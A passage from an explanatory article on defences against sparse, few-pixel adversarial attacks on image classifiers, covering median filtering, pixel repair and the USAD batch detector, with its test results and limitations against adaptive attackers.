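An attacker who knows about the filter can group the changed pixels. Take a solid white block of 4 by 5 pixels on a dark, even background. With a 3-by-3 window, each corner of the block has only four white values among its nine, so the filter erases it. Every other pixel in the block has at least six, so 16 of the 20 changed pixels survive. Grouped pixels can be very effective. With two 3-by-3 patches, Zhong and Liu left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 1.7% robust accuracy. Their result shows that an attacker loses little by having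 to group pixels. It doesn't show how well such an attack would work through a filter, which would trim the corners off these patches too.

Filtering also removes detail that the classifier needs. In Kotyan and Vargas's tests, smoothing stopped most few-pixel attacks, but the network then misclassified more than half of the unaltered images.

Pixel repair is meant to avoid the blur by changing only suspicious pixels. Morshed and colleagues list it among the main defences against one-pixel attacks, alongside anomaly detection, input transformations and robust training, and name selective pixel recovery as a priority for future research. A simple repair program could find pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours and replace them with a local average. One-pixel attacks usually need a large change of colour, so many of the altered pixels should stand out. But the program might also erase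 a real highlight, such as a distant lamp. An attacker who knows the rule can evade this defence too by grouping the altered pixels, so that each has altered neighbours that resemble it.

### Detecting attacks in batches

Detection leaves the picture alone and raises an alarm. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe a detector that examines a batch of incoming images, usually 50, and compares it with a set of images known to be clean:

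1. Run both sets through the classifier and record the values in the layer just before the class scores, known as features.
2. Measure how widely the features are spread in each set.
3. Add faint random noise to each image 200 times and measure how its features vary.
4. Combine the differences between the two sets into one number.
5. Mix the sets together, split them at random 100 times, and recompute the number each time. If the real number is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, raise an alarm.

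The measure of spread in the second step is

$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(z_i) - f(z_j)\|^2}{b^2}\right),$$

where $f(z_i)$ is the feature list of image $i$, $n$ is the number of images in set $Z$, and $b$ sets the scale. Each term in the sum is the similarity of two images, from 1 for identical features down to nearly 0. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the incoming ones 0.75, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.25. The detector squares the difference, so a batch can look suspicious by being too uniform or too varied.

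On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged essentially every batch of sparse-PGD examples, whether the attack had changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. The batches contained only successful adversarial examples, and the result doesn't mean that USAD can pick out an individual altered image.

An attacker can make altered images harder to detect by mixing them with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this with l-infinity attacks at 4/255. In batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of batches when 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were clean. A single altered image among 49 clean ones would be even harder to detect, and they acknowledge that detecting rare attacks requires much larger batches.

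False alarms also limit the test's use. The test allows up to 5% of clean batches to trigger one, so a service that checks 1,000 clean batches a day should expect up to 50. A harmless change in the kind of pictures people upload could add more. Zhou and colleagues suggest using an alarm to start other defences or to send the images to a person.

The tests of USAD included an attacker who knew about the detector and followed the gradient of a combined goal, raising the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's score. USAD still flagged 81.8% of batches of ten images and 99.8% of batches of 20. But this test covered only l-infinity changes, and the iterative attacks took just five steps, so an attack with more steps might do better. The combined goal also gave its two parts fixed weights. An attacker who needs only a wrong label, however unconfident, could put more weight on avoiding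 detection.

An attacker with a pixel budget could adapt in the same way. GRS keeps a swap only if it shrinks the correct class's lead, and it could also require that the detector's score stay low. Until someone runs that attack, near-perfect detection of sparse-PGD examples has been shown only for attackers who don't try to evade the detector.
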